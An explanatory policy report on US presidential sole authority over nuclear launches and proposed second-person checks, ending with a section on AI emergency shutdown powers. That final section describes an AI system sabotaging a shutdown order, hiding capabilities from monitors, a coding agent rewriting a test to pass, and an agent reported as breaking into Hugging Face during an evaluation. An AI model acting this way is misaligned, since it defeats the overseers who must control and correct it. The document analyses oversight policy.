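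Accounts differ on how strongly the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown had better access to information, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

#### June 3, 1980

The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time. *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's Department of Defense memorandum to Carter, is the main source for the times below.

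| Time after first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and soon 200. NORAD sees none. |
| Under 2 minutes | Strategic Air Command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. |
| 6 minutes | Its screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly from the early-warning radars. |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer opens a display conference. |
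| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen lists 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. The officer moves up to a threat assessment conference. |
| 32 minutes | The conference ends, after NORAD has reported that there is no attack. |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert. |

A faulty chip was replacing zeros with twos in the messages that NORAD sent out. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so its staff could not see what everyone else was seeing. The duty officers suspected an error from the start because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense. But people kept following the checklists, and the Pacific airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A note from Brzezinski (1980) records that Carter read a fact sheet on the episode two days later. The error came back on June 6, while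 NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again.

In the most famous story from these months, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing, and Carter slept through the alarm. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, heard the story from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places it in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems more likely, given the hour and because the faulty chip produced numbers like 2,200.

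#### January 25, 1995

Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Their warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who later said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system (Inter Press Service, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe*, 2019).

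Russia has published nothing like Brown's memoranda, so the timeline is much rougher. Blair and two colleagues wrote in 1997 that officials took about eight minutes to conclude that the rocket posed no threat, only a few minutes before their deadline to respond. The rocket landed near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the episode was as dangerous as people usually say.

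Of these alarms, only the one in 1995 reached a head of state. Blair adds that warning officers notified George W. Bush and Barack Obama of ambiguous missile launches in real time several times, which he says never happened during the Cold War. More countries now test missiles, and some of the missiles can change course, so officers have to call the president earlier and with less information.

#### What stopped them

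Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near launching a nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged that the computers were wrong. Both the satellites and the radars had contradicted the screens. The National Security Archive reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, because officers might have been more nervous if the false alarm had coincided with a real Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The Soviets might also have reacted to the American response. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers could see the bombers getting ready and start their own alert, and an official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

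Blair writes that in the two scariest episodes, the Air Force immediately fired the warning crews for taking eight minutes to cancel the alarm when the rules allowed three. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause officers to ignore a real one. A warning system that misses fewer attacks will tend to produce more false alarms, and a short deadline leaves less time to tell them from real ones.

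### Who writes the menu

If a warning reaches the president, other people have already decided most of what he will see. General Lee Butler, who once ran the strategic forces, said the military never really accepted the official policy of being able to absorb a first wave of attacks before responding. Its planners built a process that "powerfully biased the president's decision" toward launching before the first warhead arrived. Insiders call this "jamming" the president. Blair writes that in some scenarios the briefing on the president's options may last 30 seconds, and then he has six minutes or less to decide. People who play the president in exercises still complain about it.

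A president with sole authority to order a nuclear strike may not know what the strike he chooses would do. Blair says that a Cold War president who picked a strike meant to spare Soviet cities would have destroyed all the major ones, because of how planners had drawn up the targets. This danger is easy to miss because the order would look like a valid presidential decision from the outside.

Sharon Weiner, of American University, and Moritz Kütt, of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit to study how people decide when they play a president who learns that missiles are approaching. According to IFSH's summary, *15 Minutes to Save the World*, participants have 15 minutes to decide how to respond, and their options include strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Between September and December 2021, the researchers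 worked with Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security to run one experiment and two controlled observations with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

The great majority of participants chose one of the three strikes on offer. Kütt told The Guardian that "only very few decided not to respond," in an article that ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* reproduces. Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. The researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as nuclear policy assumes.

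That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Unlike the students and policy staff who took part, a president has met their advisers and may have rehearsed. Participants also knew that nobody would die, which could have made them either more careless or more willing to play along. Because the simulation offered three strikes, they may have felt that choosing one was the point of the exercise. Their choices alone are not enough to separate the effect of the menu from the effect of the deadline. But a real president also gets a menu of strikes, so that part of the design is fairly realistic. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a data archive. The transcripts were set for release in December 2025 and should let other researchers check how participants reasoned.

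Survey experiments have larger samples but are much less realistic. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested nearly 3,000 Americans and found that several mental habits raised support for nuclear strikes, including judging by gut feeling, becoming numb to large numbers of deaths, and rating an option by comparing it with the alternatives. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected deaths of American soldiers rose. An adviser who opens with that projection may therefore change the decision without saying anything false.

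### What the public thinks of sole authority

In a 2023 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Carnegie Corporation of New York, about six in ten Americans said they were uncomfortable with the president having sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In 2019, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that about two-thirds favored requiring Congress to declare war before any first use.

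These polls measure unease about who decides, but they are weak evidence that the public would restrain a president in a crisis. Blair cites survey research by Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which respondents would tolerate the deaths of 100 foreign civilians for every American soldier killed. A president considering a first strike to save American troops might well expect public support.

### How much a clean record proves

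The main counterargument is that sole authority has existed since the 1940s, through Korea, Cuba, Vietnam and Watergate, and no president has launched a nuclear weapon out of anger or because of a false alarm. This record is real evidence against a high annual risk. If the chance of such a launch had been 10 percent a year since 1948, the odds of 78 years without one would be worse than 1 in 3,000.

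But the clean record does not rule out risks that most people would find intolerable. If the chance of a disaster were just under 4 percent a year, the country would have had about a 5 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one, which is unlikely but not absurd, and the chance of one in the next twenty years would be better than even. Counting by president makes the sample smaller. Fourteen people have held the authority, starting with Truman, and their clean record is just about compatible with nearly one president in five being the kind who would give a disastrous launch order. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk may be far lower. They also treat every year or president as an equal and independent test, when a few bad weeks probably carry most of the danger.

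The record is also incomplete. On May 28, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and the public did not learn about it for more than thirty years.

Most of the false alarms are poor evidence of how presidents behave, because officers and independent sensors stopped them first. The most important danger is a leader having only minutes to judge a warning that looks real. The known cases of this are Yeltsin in 1995 and whatever ambiguous launches reached Bush and Obama. Nobody fired, but a handful of calm responses, all in years when Washington and Moscow were not close to war, is very weak evidence of what a president would do in a crisis.

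## Would requiring a second person's agreement make nuclear use safer?

Requiring a second person's agreement would probably make nuclear use safer, but mainly for first use, and only if the president cannot quickly replace that person. The requirement could stop an order that a president gave in anger or because of a misunderstanding. It would do little about false alarms, because nearly every proposal exempts the response to an attack that seems to be under way.

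Most of the plans would require concurrence, meaning an order takes effect only if a second named official agrees. Some would require only consultation, so the president must ask others first but can ignore their answer. In *NC3 Decision Making*, written for the Nautilus Institute, Wellerstein found few serious proposals and little systematic comparison of them, so the debate depends much more on argument than on evidence.

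### Who would have to agree

Days after the 2017 Senate hearing, Columbia University professors Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* allowing a first strike only after the defense secretary had certified that the order was valid and the attorney general had certified that it was legal. Either official could name someone to act for them.

"Valid" here means that the order definitely came from the president. The secretary would check who gave the order and the attorney general would check whether it was legal. Neither would judge whether the strike was a good idea, so a lawful but foolish order would pass. A secretary who thought a strike was insane might still refuse to sign, but he would be exceeding his role under the plan. The plan also guards against a hacker or rogue aide sending an order in the president's name. Blair thought it one of the strongest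 proposals, but warned that the attorney general could become a rubber stamp unless lawyers drew up firm guidelines in advance.

Blair wanted to abolish first use. In case the government kept it, he proposed a fallback in which more people would decide a broader question. Senior legislators, including the Speaker of the House, the Senate's president pro tempore, and the leaders of four defense and intelligence committees, would vote on the strike. In an emergency, the Speaker and the president pro tempore could act for the rest. The defense secretary would then have to confirm that the strike served the national interest, and the attorney general that it was legal.

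Blair also wanted to change the route of the order, which now goes straight from the Pentagon command center to the crews. He would send a first-use order through the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command, so that they could stop it. This may be the most important detail in any of the plans, because a veto does little if the order can bypass the person who holds it.

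The Markey–Lieu bills would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, has a narrower bill, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, which would require a certificate from the defense secretary. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed in 2018 that the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker, have to agree to any nuclear use, including retaliation.

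The times in this table are rough estimates, because none of the plans sets a deadline for the second official.

| Plan | Who must agree | To what | In which cases | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general | The order is from the president and is legal | First use, except under enemy attack | Minutes if both are on the call, hours with a real legal review |
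| Blair | Senior legislators, then the defense secretary and attorney general | The strike itself, its value to national security and its legality | First use | Minutes for the emergency version, hours or days for the full group |
| Markey–Lieu | Both houses of Congress | A declaration of war that authorizes the strike | First use | Days or weeks |
| Peters | Defense secretary | The president's decision is valid and legal | First use, with three exceptions | Minutes to hours |
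| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | Vice president and Speaker | The strike itself | Any use | Minutes if both are on the call |

Congress has voted for war quickly after attacks on the United States. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2002, when the United States would be starting the war, Congress voted on invading Iraq about three weeks after President George W. Bush asked it to.

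Some critics of sole authority would require the president to consult others without giving them a veto. Jeffrey Lewis, of the Middlebury Institute, and Bruno Tertrais, of a French strategic research foundation, want Congress to require the president to confer with at least the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when time allows.

### What the Peters bill would do

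The Peters bill forbids spending money on a first-use strike unless the president decides that the strike is in the country's best interests and the defense secretary certifies to five congressional leaders that the decision is "valid and legal". The secretary must send the certificate within the seven days before the strike, and could do so as late as a minute before launch.

Under the bill, the real check on the president would be the secretary, who would also have to certify legality, though the attorney general's opinion would not be required. Congressional leaders would receive a letter but have no power to object, and Congress would not vote, even though Peters's office describes the bill as a means for Congress to check the president.

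The president does not need the certificate under a declaration of war, in response to a nuclear attack on the United States or a listed ally, or in a "launch-on-warning scenario". The first exception covers even a conventional war, so if Congress declared one, the president could use nuclear weapons in it without the secretary's certificate. Members of Congress worried about this situation in the 1970s.

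The bill is stricter than it looks because it counts an attack as nuclear only if a weapon has exploded on the territory of the United States or a listed ally. If an enemy destroyed an American fleet at sea with a nuclear weapon, an American nuclear reply would count as first use, and the secretary would have to certify it.

The bill also includes no way to enforce the requirement at the moment of launch. Missile crews check the codes in their orders, but those codes don't show whether the secretary has written to the Speaker. Unless the Pentagon changed its procedures, a president who ignored the law could still launch missiles, and Congress could respond only afterwards.

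### Where the bills stand

Congress has passed none of them. Lieu introduced H.R. 669, the current House version of the Markey–Lieu bill, on January 23, 2025, and it went to the Foreign Affairs and Armed Services committees. As of May 2026, the unofficial tracker congress.wiki showed no further progress. Markey's Senate version, S. 192, would forbid federal funding for a first strike that Congress had not authorized. Peters introduced H.R. 3564 with two other members on May 21, 2025, and it went to the same two House committees that day. As of June 2026, the legislation tracker LegiPlex listed no later action and no Senate companion.

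All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. According to *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (Singh, 2018), the 2017 version of Markey–Lieu had 81 House co-sponsors, one of them a Republican. None of the three bills seems likely to pass without broader support.

### What other nuclear states do

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and some seem to involve more people in the decision to use them than the United States does. Lewis and Tertrais studied all nine for *The Finger on the Button* (2019). Secrecy makes this research difficult, and they found that almost nobody had published on the subject since a 1975 report to the House. Their conclusions in *Pressing the Button* (2019) differ in places from Singh's.

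| Country | Singh | Lewis and Tertrais |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Highly centralized | Collective in practice, even if the prime minister can legally decide alone |
| France | Highly centralized | One person, close to the US model |
| Russia | In between, and unclear who has authority | One person, close to the US model |
| China | More collective | More collective, though perhaps not under Xi Jinping |
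| India, Pakistan, Israel | More collective | Collective in practice |
| North Korea | Highly centralized | Very little information |

The disagreement about Britain is partly about what counts as sole authority. A prime minister may hold the legal authority alone and still be expected to decide with colleagues, who can remove a prime minister far more easily than a cabinet can remove a president. The writers seem unsure about Russia. Most of these governments also claim to have a two-person rule, but only some versions of that rule would restrain the leader. Lewis and Tertrais point out that the phrase may refer to two officers turning keys, two halves of a code, or a second official who has to be present when the leader gives the order.

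Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard states with collective decisions as less credible. This is weak evidence against the claim that requiring a second person's agreement would ruin deterrence. If specialists cannot tell who decides in Pakistan or China, foreign governments may not know either, and they would have little reason to discount a threat because of a veto they are not sure exists. The finding also may not apply to the United States, which, unlike India and Pakistan, promises to defend dozens of allies with its nuclear weapons.

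### Deterrence and allies

Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the fullest case against these reforms in the Texas National Security Review's *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* She argues that one person can act faster and more secretly than 535 members of Congress. If Congress failed to authorize a strike in time, the weapons could not be used when needed, and adversaries who expected this might exploit it. She doubts that any president could get a nuclear strike through today's Congress "even with an infinite timeline".

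The usual reply is that the plans would not restrict retaliation. Betts and Waxman call the worry about delay "misplaced" for this reason, and the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) that most situations would leave time for several people to decide. These replies address the fear that an enemy could strike the United States and escape punishment, but not Whitlark's argument about the threat to strike first. Singh, who favors requiring a second signature within the executive branch, says that deadlock or open dissent, more than delay, is the main problem with limiting first use because it could make American threats less credible.

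Secrecy is a separate objection, and it is very strong against Markey–Lieu. A public debate on whether to launch a first strike would warn the target, which might then fire first. Some supporters of the bill may see this as an advantage, because it would make a surprise first strike practically impossible. But they are then in effect arguing for a ban on first use and should defend it as one. The objection doesn't apply to requiring the defense secretary's agreement, because a phone call to the secretary wouldn't warn the target.

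The political scientist Brendan Green thinks technology is making it more feasible to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they are used, so speed and secrecy are becoming more valuable, according to a summary by Jackson, Tannenwald and colleagues in *Policy Roundtable*. If a president wants that option, requiring a second signature would make the strike slower and harder to keep secret. But this is also the option for which a hasty decision is most dangerous, since any enemy weapons that survive the strike are likely to be launched at American cities.

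The hardest case is an enemy that appears about to launch. Blair worried that the Markey–Lieu bill would constrain a president even if North Korea was plainly preparing to fire. Betts and Waxman's plan would delay the president much less, though a few minutes might still matter. But preparations to attack are very hard to tell from preparations to defend, so a second opinion would also be especially useful in this case.

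Whitlark also shares Senator Rubio's worry that allies who doubted American promises might build their own nuclear weapons. How serious this worry is depends on the plan. An ally losing a conventional war would have to wait for a vote in Congress under Markey–Lieu, but only for the agreement of two people who work for the president under a cabinet plan. Lewis and Tertrais note that NATO already requires all members of its council to agree before the alliance uses nuclear weapons, though the United States, Britain and France can each act alone. The allies have lived with the collective rule for decades, but that may be because an American president could ignore it.

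### Who is in command

At the 2017 hearing, General Kehler warned that conflicting signals about whose orders count could confuse or paralyze the forces. Betts and Waxman reply that the confusion already exists. Under today's rules, an officer who receives a bizarre order must either obey it or commit what may be mutiny, based on his own legal opinion. Under a certification rule, he could wait for the missing signature. They say this would put insubordination "on firm legal footing". Singh similarly likes the idea because it would spare officers from judging the legality of a launch order themselves.

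This is a good reply if everyone can see whether the signature is there. It would be strongest if the defense secretary had his own code and crews could not launch without it. It is much weaker for a rule that exists only on paper, because an officer might hear the president call the law unconstitutional while the secretary calls the order void, which is what Kehler feared.

Whitlark prefers reforms that leave the launch process unchanged. She would educate presidents about nuclear weapons and have them practice making decisions under stress. She recalls that even Kennedy, who knew the subject well, balked on learning that one Soviet missile landing near a city might kill 600,000 people. Defense and legal officials would also discuss possible uses of force with Congress in peacetime, and Congress could refuse to fund new weapons until the president consulted it. These seem like good ideas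 whatever one thinks of requiring a second signature, but they all depend on the president being willing to learn. If the president is unwilling, she points to the 25th Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve. Blair thought that process would probably be too slow, because a launch takes minutes. A rule that delayed the launch would give the amendment a better chance of working.

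Green doubts that new checks would hold, because Eisenhower found ways around limits that Congress had set in this area. He also thinks the change would look partisan, and that the president is best placed to make a nuclear decision legitimate because he answers to the whole country. That last point supports requiring the president's consent for any launch, but it's a poor reason for letting a president launch when his own defense secretary objects.

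### Can Congress impose a veto?

The constitutional objection is that Congress may declare war and pay for weapons but may not tell the commander in chief how to fight. Singh notes that the framers changed Congress's power from making war to declaring it, and dropped a clause from the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, that had let Congress direct military operations. He infers that directing operations belongs to the president alone.

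Other scholars, including Saikrishna Prakash, argue that Congress has complete power over the military and that the president commands only where Congress has given no instructions. Markey goes further, declaring in the findings of his 2025 amendment that a first strike without a declaration of war "would violate the Constitution". Waxman told Blair that the arguments for Congress's power to restrict first use are strong, but that the Justice Department would probably disagree. Courts usually leave such disputes to Congress and the president.

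A law might therefore pass and still not settle the matter. In 2005, Congress restricted interrogation methods over Bush's objections. He signed the bill but stated that he would interpret it in line with his constitutional powers. A president could do the same with a first-use law, and nobody would know until a crisis whether he considered himself bound by it.

Congress's own participation is the most legally doubtful part. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot veto executive decisions, because Congress can bind the executive only by passing a bill in both houses and presenting it to the president. Blair's committee of legislators and a veto for the Speaker both look vulnerable under that ruling. Markey–Lieu avoids this problem by requiring the whole Congress to act, but that takes far longer.

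A president could also use an executive order to require a second signature, the approach Betts and Waxman would prefer. That would avoid the constitutional fight, but the president or any successor could revoke the order. Revoking it quietly might be hard once two departments had built their procedures around it.

### A second official the president can fire

The defense secretary and the attorney general serve at the president's pleasure. If one of them refused to sign, the president could fire him and ask the next person.

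A president could get around a second person's refusal by turning to someone else, as Nixon did in October 1973. He told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The third in line, Robert Bork, fired the prosecutor that evening, so the two refusals delayed the order by only a few hours. Public outcry later forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, but nobody can reverse a nuclear strike.

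A president may not have to follow the official line of succession. In November 2020, Trump fired Defense Secretary Mark Esper and made Christopher Miller acting secretary the same day, passing over Esper's deputy. Federal law gives presidents a wide choice of temporary replacements, although lawyers dispute whether it applies when the president fired the previous official. Acting officials normally have the full powers of the office. The Peters bill does not mention them, so a president could presumably appoint an acting secretary during a crisis and have him sign the certificate. Betts and Waxman would let officials name stand-ins, which is sensible because people are often out of reach, but it also gives a president more people he might ask.

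Requiring approval from an official the president can fire is therefore closer to a delay than a veto, though the delay has some value. Firing a defense secretary for refusing to approve a nuclear strike is a drastic act, and both the successor and everyone on the call would understand why it had happened. Officers would have a lawful reason to wait, and the vice president would have grounds to call the cabinet together. A president who had lost his temper might well stop there. But a president who had planned ahead would already have chosen a compliant secretary, and giving the secretary this power would give presidents another reason to choose one.

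Requiring a senior officer's agreement would not solve the problem, because a president can also remove the head of Strategic Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Trump removed Chairman Charles Q. Brown in February 2025. And if a general could veto the president, the country would give up part of the civilian control that sole authority was meant to secure.

The main attraction of the plan by Gronlund, Wright and Fetter is that the president cannot fire the vice president or the Speaker. The Speaker is more independent than the vice president and may belong to the other party, but including the Speaker raises the constitutional problem. The speakership can also be vacant, as it was for three weeks in October 2023. The vice president is probably the better choice. Presidential candidates choose running mates partly for loyalty, yet in January 2021 Mike Pence refused Trump's demand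 that he reject electoral votes, and Trump could not replace him. But Pence also declined to invoke the 25th Amendment a few days later, so a vice president who refuses a president's demand may still be unwilling to act against the president.

If Congress did choose a cabinet officer, it could prevent the president from getting a signature at once by firing an officer who refused. A law could allow only an official whom the Senate had confirmed to that post to sign, or bar any replacement from certifying the same strike for two days after a refusal. The president could still fire the officer under either rule. The Peters bill contains no such rule.

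### Why the plans exempt an attack under way

In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack with land-based missiles, officers notify the president between four and nine minutes after the launch. The first warheads land around minute 27, and the president has to choose a response by about minute 17 for American missiles to launch before then.

A second official would have to be on the line within those few minutes. Blair writes that advisers often failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, and that sometimes the president and the head of Strategic Command were alone on the call. An official who did join would hear the same hurried briefing as the president and have no independent way to check it. Blair could not see how a second approval would reduce the danger of a misreading under those conditions.

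The other objections to requiring a second person's agreement are also strongest in the case of retaliation. If two people had to agree, an attacker could prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off either one. Most critics of sole authority also accept that the Constitution lets a president respond to an attack without asking Congress.

Gronlund, Wright and Fetter disagree with the exemption. In their plan, the vice president and the Speaker would have to agree even during an attack, but the president would regain sole authority if the command center could not reach other officials, which covers the case where they are dead or missing. The plan would give two more people the chance to stop a launch during a false alarm. If they blocked a launch and the attack was real, the United States would have to rely on its submarines and on a command system that might not survive the attack.

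Someone also has to decide when an exemption applies. The Markey–Lieu bill leaves that to the president. The Peters bill handles retaliation better, because a strike qualifies only if the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly confirm that a nuclear attack has taken place. But its launch-on-warning exception doesn't specify who makes the judgment. That exception applies whenever American warning systems have detected a missile, nuclear or not, on course to hit the United States or a listed ally. One conventional missile fired at a South Korean air base would be enough. In a war in Korea, one of the likelier settings for American first use, the requirement for a second person's agreement could stop applying on the first day.

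## Who could order an AI emergency shutdown in the United States?

As of early December 2026, no federal law specifically authorizes an official to shut down a dangerous AI system. The president can declare a national emergency and try to use older laws. Several proposals would create a shutdown power, but they differ on who would hold it. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to sole authority, because one cabinet secretary would both determine that an AI emergency exists and issue the emergency order, after consulting two other officials who could not block either decision. At the other extreme, a bill drafted by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would let only a federal judge halt a model.

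### What the president can do now

On December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared on the Senate floor that AI was a national emergency. No vote followed, and the declaration changed no law. As Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act.

A president could declare a national emergency without anyone's agreement, but the declaration alone would not shut down an AI system. The president has to name the statutes whose standby powers he wants to use, and Congress wrote those statutes for other dangers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers threats that come at least in substantial part from abroad, so it is a poor fit for an American company's model running in an American data center. The Communications Act lets the president close wire communication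 facilities in a war or under threat of war. A government lawyer might argue that this includes the cables into a data center, but that would be a stretch. An emergency lasts a year unless the president renews it, and he can veto a congressional resolution to end it sooner.

The Commerce Department can use export controls without an emergency declaration. It took export-control action against Anthropic models in June 2026 and has since lifted it. These controls govern what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, so they can stop a model only indirectly. But a company that could not tell which users were foreign might have to withdraw the model from everyone.

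The executive order on AI that President Donald Trump signed on June 2 did not add a shutdown power. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a summary by a law firm's lobbying team, describes the order as setting up "a voluntary vetting regime" for advanced models.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The bill would let one secretary shut down an AI system without anyone's agreement. Lieu is also a sponsor of the bill that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first without a vote of Congress. The two bills can be consistent because a company can usually restart a model after a shutdown, whereas nobody can recall a missile after launch.

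The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the July 13 text on Lieu's website, would require the homeland security secretary to determine that a "covered incident has occurred". The secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could go ahead even if both objected. The bill does not set a minimum length for the consultation or require a record of the advice, so a short phone call would probably be enough.

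The secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". That could mean suspending a few accounts, cutting off all users, stopping the model from answering requests, or shutting it down completely.

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
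- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary could not act on a warning alone, because an incident must already have occurred. If intelligence agencies learned that a model was about to attack a power grid, the secretary would have to wait for the attack or determine that some earlier step already qualified as an incident.

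A secretary who wanted to find a covered incident at a large AI company probably could, because only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm. Loss of control usually means that people cannot readily stop the system, but the bill's definition leaves that condition out. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The real limit would be the requirement that the order be proportionate, which the company could enforce only by appealing.

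The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to find a system's flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. This is unclear. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and an agent that has broken into another company has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running. The model was also unreleased, and the bill covers companies that offer their systems to others. Lieu's draft predates OpenAI's disclosure of the breach, which may explain why the bill handles such a case badly.

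The bill would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and only to companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The secretary would therefore both issue the orders and help decide which companies have to obey them.

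A company would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it. The secretary could order a shutdown immediately, without waiting for the report, but may have no other way of learning about the incident, because evidence that an AI system has misbehaved will often be in the company's own records. In the nuclear system, the government owns the satellites and radars that warn of an attack.

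A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and records of its activity, warn users, and confirm that it has complied. The secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no deadline for the court, though appeals courts can normally pause an agency's order while they consider it.

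The bill sets no end date for an order and does not require the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. The secretary must report to Congress on the finding and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no special power to cancel the order. A shutdown based on a false alarm could last until the secretary lifted it or a court intervened.

The secretary could not physically switch off a model and would depend on the company to obey. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The maximum fine is more than fourteen times the daily revenue from the technology at a company that barely meets the revenue test, but a much larger company might be willing to pay it while fighting the order in court. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, but a determined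 company might keep running its model until a judge ordered it to stop.

The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. On November 18, House Democrats chose Lieu as their caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. He wants the bill passed before this Congress ends on January 3. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

### Other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the government act before an incident. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Because this power covers development, it could apply to a model still in training, which the Kill Switch Act might not cover.

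Witnesses at the 2017 Senate hearing on nuclear weapons could describe clear cases of an imminent attack but could not define one. An imminent AI catastrophe is probably even harder to recognize, because nobody has seen one and there is no warning sign comparable to missiles on a launchpad.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the bill, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place, but she had not released the text by November 26.

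On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but do not identify who would decide that a model poses such a danger. They were still asking experts for comments on the text. Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

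Anthropic's draft is the only one of these proposals that clearly requires concurrence. The company shared it privately with members of Congress, and *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the main terms. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department could act only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

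The judge could halt a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies has caused damage on that scale, but the test concerns what a model might do, so a judge might still have been able to use the power.

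Anthropic has an interest in making it hard for the government to stop its models. Requiring a judge's approval still solves a problem that remains in most plans to require a second person's approval for a nuclear launch, because a president cannot fire a federal judge for refusing. Going to court can also be quick. In June 1971, the government asked a federal judge in New York to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and got a temporary order the same day. It lost in the Supreme Court about two weeks later. This is a decent model for an emergency AI order, with a quick temporary decision and a more careful one soon afterwards. However, judging whether an AI system is about to escape is harder than judging a newspaper article.

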